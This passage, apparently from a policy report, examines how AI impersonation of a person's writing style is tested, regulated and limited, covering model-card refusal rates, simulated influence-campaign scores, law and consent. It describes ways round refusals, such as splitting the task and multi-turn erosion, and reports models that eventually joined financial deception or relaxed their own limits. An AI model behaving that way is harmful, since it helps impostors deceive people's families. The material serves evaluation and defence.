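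The published refusal rates are too broad to answer the question. Anthropic tested single requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to 94.67% of the harmful requests without a system prompt (the standing instructions that a product gives its model) and to 99.53% with the one used on Anthropic's website. It refused none of the benign requests without the system prompt and 0.34% with it.

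If impersonation were one of the 16 equal-sized areas, a model could comply with 80% of the impersonation requests and still score 95% overall, provided it made no mistakes elsewhere. Developers would have to report the impersonation rate separately for it to be useful.

Harmful responses were about 11 times as common without the website's instructions (5.33% against 0.47%), though most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 in that setting came from requests about illegal drugs. An impostor can build a tool on the model without those instructions, so evaluators should test it that way too. Anthropic ran both tests without the further safeguards it applies to the model in use, which would presumably catch some of the harmful responses.

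Testing with single requests probably makes refusals look more reliable than they are. Shi and colleagues report that all the models they tested, including those that refused a direct request, eventually took part in scenarios involving financial deception. Anthropic's reviewers noticed that Mythos 5.1 sometimes helped before it had established what the user wanted, and sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set.

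Fiction is a difficult case. When asked for a scene in a novel with a deceptive phone call about polling stations, Mythos 5.1 engaged with the scene but left out the script of the call, because the script would work just as well outside the novel. A convincing fake email from a real minister would also work outside the novel, and so would a good parody if somebody removed its label.

An impostor can also split up the task by asking the model for a friendly note in Anna's style, which looks harmless, and adding the request for money themselves. A model that refuses only when money comes up would barely slow them down, but one that refuses to imitate any private person would also refuse Anna when she wants help writing in her own style. A refusal test can show how many honest users each rule would turn away, but the developer still has to choose between the rules.

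### What developers' rules and reports cover

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, forbid impersonation along with fraud, scams and spam. They also forbid the use of someone's likeness without consent in ways that could confuse people about what is authentic. They give photorealistic images and voices as examples of likeness but don't mention writing style, which could arguably count. In early 2021, OpenAI's rules excluded some products altogether, including tweet and Instagram post generators.

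Anthropic's *Usage Policy* prohibits impersonating real people to attribute content falsely or mislead an audience about its origin, but it allows clearly disclosed parody, satire and fiction. It also prohibits building tools for "scaled impersonation" and creating content that falsely appears to come from a real candidate or official. Ghostwriting isn't among the listed exceptions, though it presumably doesn't count as deceptive.

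Safety frameworks, which set out the capabilities that would make a developer add safeguards or delay a release, cover manipulation more than impersonation. OpenAI removed persuasion from the capabilities tracked in its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, leaving it to other policies. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. Under Anthropic's compliance framework, which has two tiers, a model reaches Tier 1 if it can automate more than half of the infrastructure steps in an influence campaign that would normally take several sophisticated actors. It reaches Tier 2 if it can run such a campaign from start to finish with less than 10% human oversight and can also build relationships, exploit trust and change people's beliefs over time without their noticing.

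To test this, Anthropic put the helpful-only model in a simulated set of social networks and told it to run a campaign lasting several weeks. The simulation included obstacles such as account bans. In one scenario the model tried to discourage a candidate's voters, and in the other it tried to inflame divisions within a country. It ran each scenario eight times at each of three levels of difficulty. These are the median scores at the hardest level, out of 32:

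| Helpful-only model | Voter suppression | Domestic polarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 29.5 | 28.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 23.5 | 26.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18.5 | 22.0 |

Anthropic placed the Mythos 5.1 scores within the range for Tier 2 but called the result inconclusive. The model scored close to the maximum, so the test could no longer distinguish between models near the threshold. The targets were also simulated users, so the test couldn't show whether a real person would come to trust the model. Both problems would affect an impersonation test that used another model in place of Anna's brother. Anthropic had earlier judged the helpful-only Opus 5 to be "well below" the capability for an autonomous operation, although it scored only 2.5 to 6 points lower than Mythos 5.1.

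These campaigns also require a different skill. Someone who invents a citizen has to make her plausible and build trust in her from nothing, while someone who impersonates Anna has to make her recognisable and can use the trust people already have in her. A model could therefore fall short of Tier 2 and still be good enough to deceive Anna's family.

The Fable 5.1 card has no section on imitating named people in writing, and its results on harmful requests and influence campaigns include no such test. The card for Fable 5.2, released in November, also has a section on influence campaigns. Mowshowitz's topic-by-topic commentary on that card has no heading for impersonation, though it could have left out a small test. Developers may also run tests that they don't publish, but none of these cards seems to include a pass rate comparable to those in *IMPersona*.

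### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains transparency duties in Article 50, with August 2, 2026, as their original starting date. Four of them are relevant:

- Providers must design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious.
- Providers of systems that generate text must mark the output as artificial in a form that machines can read, as far as this is technically feasible.
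- Organisations that publish generated text to inform the public about matters of public interest must disclose its origin, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility.
- Organisations that use a system to make deepfakes must disclose this, but the Act's definition of a deepfake covers only images, audio and video.

A forged email to Anna's brother isn't a deepfake under this definition, and nobody publishes it to inform the public. The marking duty could apply to the company whose model wrote it, but marks in text are fragile, and an impostor can retype or paraphrase a short message. A mark, like an AI-text detector, also can't distinguish a forgery from an honest email that Anna drafted with the same chatbot.

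American law mainly targets the person who deceives. Fraud is illegal whatever tool the fraudster uses. The Federal Trade Commission's impersonation rule, as adopted in 2024, covers people who pose as a government body or a business. That year the Commission also proposed extending it to people who impersonate individuals, and to companies that supply the means while knowing, or having reason to know, that customers will use them for impersonation. The extension to suppliers would affect AI developers most directly, but it won't be binding unless the Commission finalizes it.

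Since 2011, it has been a crime in California to credibly impersonate a real person online without consent in order to harm, intimidate, threaten or defraud someone. An impersonation is credible if another person would reasonably believe it, or did. An acquaintance test measures something close to this credibility, but the law applies to the impersonator and also requires a harmful purpose.

Legal protections for voice and likeness generally don't extend to writing style. In 1988 an American appeals court let the singer Bette Midler sue over an advertisement that imitated her distinctive voice. Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 protects a person's name, photograph, voice and likeness, but not their writing style. It can apply to tools made primarily to produce any of the protected features without permission. Copyright protects particular sentences but not the style they're written in, and a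 2024 report by the US Copyright Office on digital replicas advised against protecting artistic style in a new federal law.

The law usually doesn't stop a developer from releasing a model that writes like Anna. An impostor may break the law by using her name to deceive someone, or by the way they got her messages. In the EU, those messages are personal data, so a company needs a legal basis to train a model on them.

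### Allowing imitation with limits

Most requests to write like a particular person are probably harmless, and many come from that person. Most people in Baumler and colleagues' study wanted to keep editing machine drafts, and a model that started closer to their own style would save them work. Someone whose illness makes typing slow might benefit much more. Politicians and executives already employ people to write in their voices. Shi and colleagues also mention uses in education, historical preservation and security testing.

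Satire is a good reason not to require the target's consent in every case, because a minister who could veto it would. Research on verifiers is another reason, since verifiers have to be tested on imitations.

Restrictions mostly affect honest users. Suppose 1 imitation request in 1,000 is fraudulent, and a model refuses 90% of the fraudulent requests and 2% of the rest. For every fraudulent request it refuses, it also refuses about 22 honest ones. That might be acceptable if the frauds are serious and honest users can rephrase, but a developer should know the ratio before choosing a restriction.

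There are several measures short of withholding a model:

- **Staged release.** OpenAI published GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months. Solaiman (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, explains that this left time between releases to analyse risks and benefits. Meanwhile, OpenAI worked with four outside research organisations and drew up a non-commercial agreement for sharing models with others.
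- **Different levels of access.** Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one model with two sets of safeguards. Everybody can use Fable, while organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research can apply for Mythos. A company could similarly reserve large-scale imitation for approved researchers.
- **Checks on training data.** The operator of a fine-tuning service can look for files that consist mainly of one person's messages, then ask that person to confirm the request.
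- **Monitoring across requests.** One person who writes in a single style every day is probably using an assistant. An account that imitates 500 people in a week deserves a closer look, even if each request seems innocent.
- **Detection tools.** OpenAI released a detector with the full GPT-2. It caught about 95% of the model's text, which the company considered too low for use on its own, and publishing it also helped people who wanted to evade it.

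Checks on training data seem to offer the most protection for the least inconvenience. They target training on a person's writing, the method that has best fooled that person's friends, and the only burden on an honest customer is one confirmation email. But an impostor can avoid the checks by training an open model on their own computer. A developer that releases open weights can't see what people do with the model, so its only remaining options are staged release and detection tools.

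### Consent of the people imitated

The most informative rows of the grid require private messages, which have to come from volunteers. Shi and colleagues obtained approval from an ethics board and had the volunteers run the processing software themselves, so nobody else saw the raw messages. The volunteers also controlled what their imitations sent during the tests. The researchers analysed only the conversations that participants had agreed to share and immediately discarded the rest.

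If a volunteer avoids embarrassment by blocking a message that mentions an illness or an old quarrel, the imitation may become less convincing than one by a real impostor, who would not hold back such details. Evaluators should at least record how many messages the volunteers block.

Public figures and people in old datasets haven't agreed to be imitated. The Enron employees were writing to their colleagues and never expected their emails to become test material. Having a verifier score imitations of them seems acceptable if nobody publishes the texts, but training a model on one employee's emails and sharing that model seems much less so. For public figures, evaluators can use published work, avoid inventing statements about private matters, and label any imitations they print.

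Outside evaluators also need to consider the model owner's rules. OpenAI allows research and benchmarking but prohibits "unsolicited safety testing", and it isn't clear which of these an impersonation test would count as. Anthropic prohibits using its models to convince people that they are interacting with a human when they aren't, which is what evaluators try to do in an acquaintance test. Evaluators would be wise to get written permission from both companies before recruiting anyone.

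Consent should cover the trained model as well as the messages. Unlike a survey, this kind of test leaves behind a working imitation of someone, which a thief could use straight away. If a participant withdraws, the researchers have to delete that person's messages and the model trained on them, along with every copy and backup.
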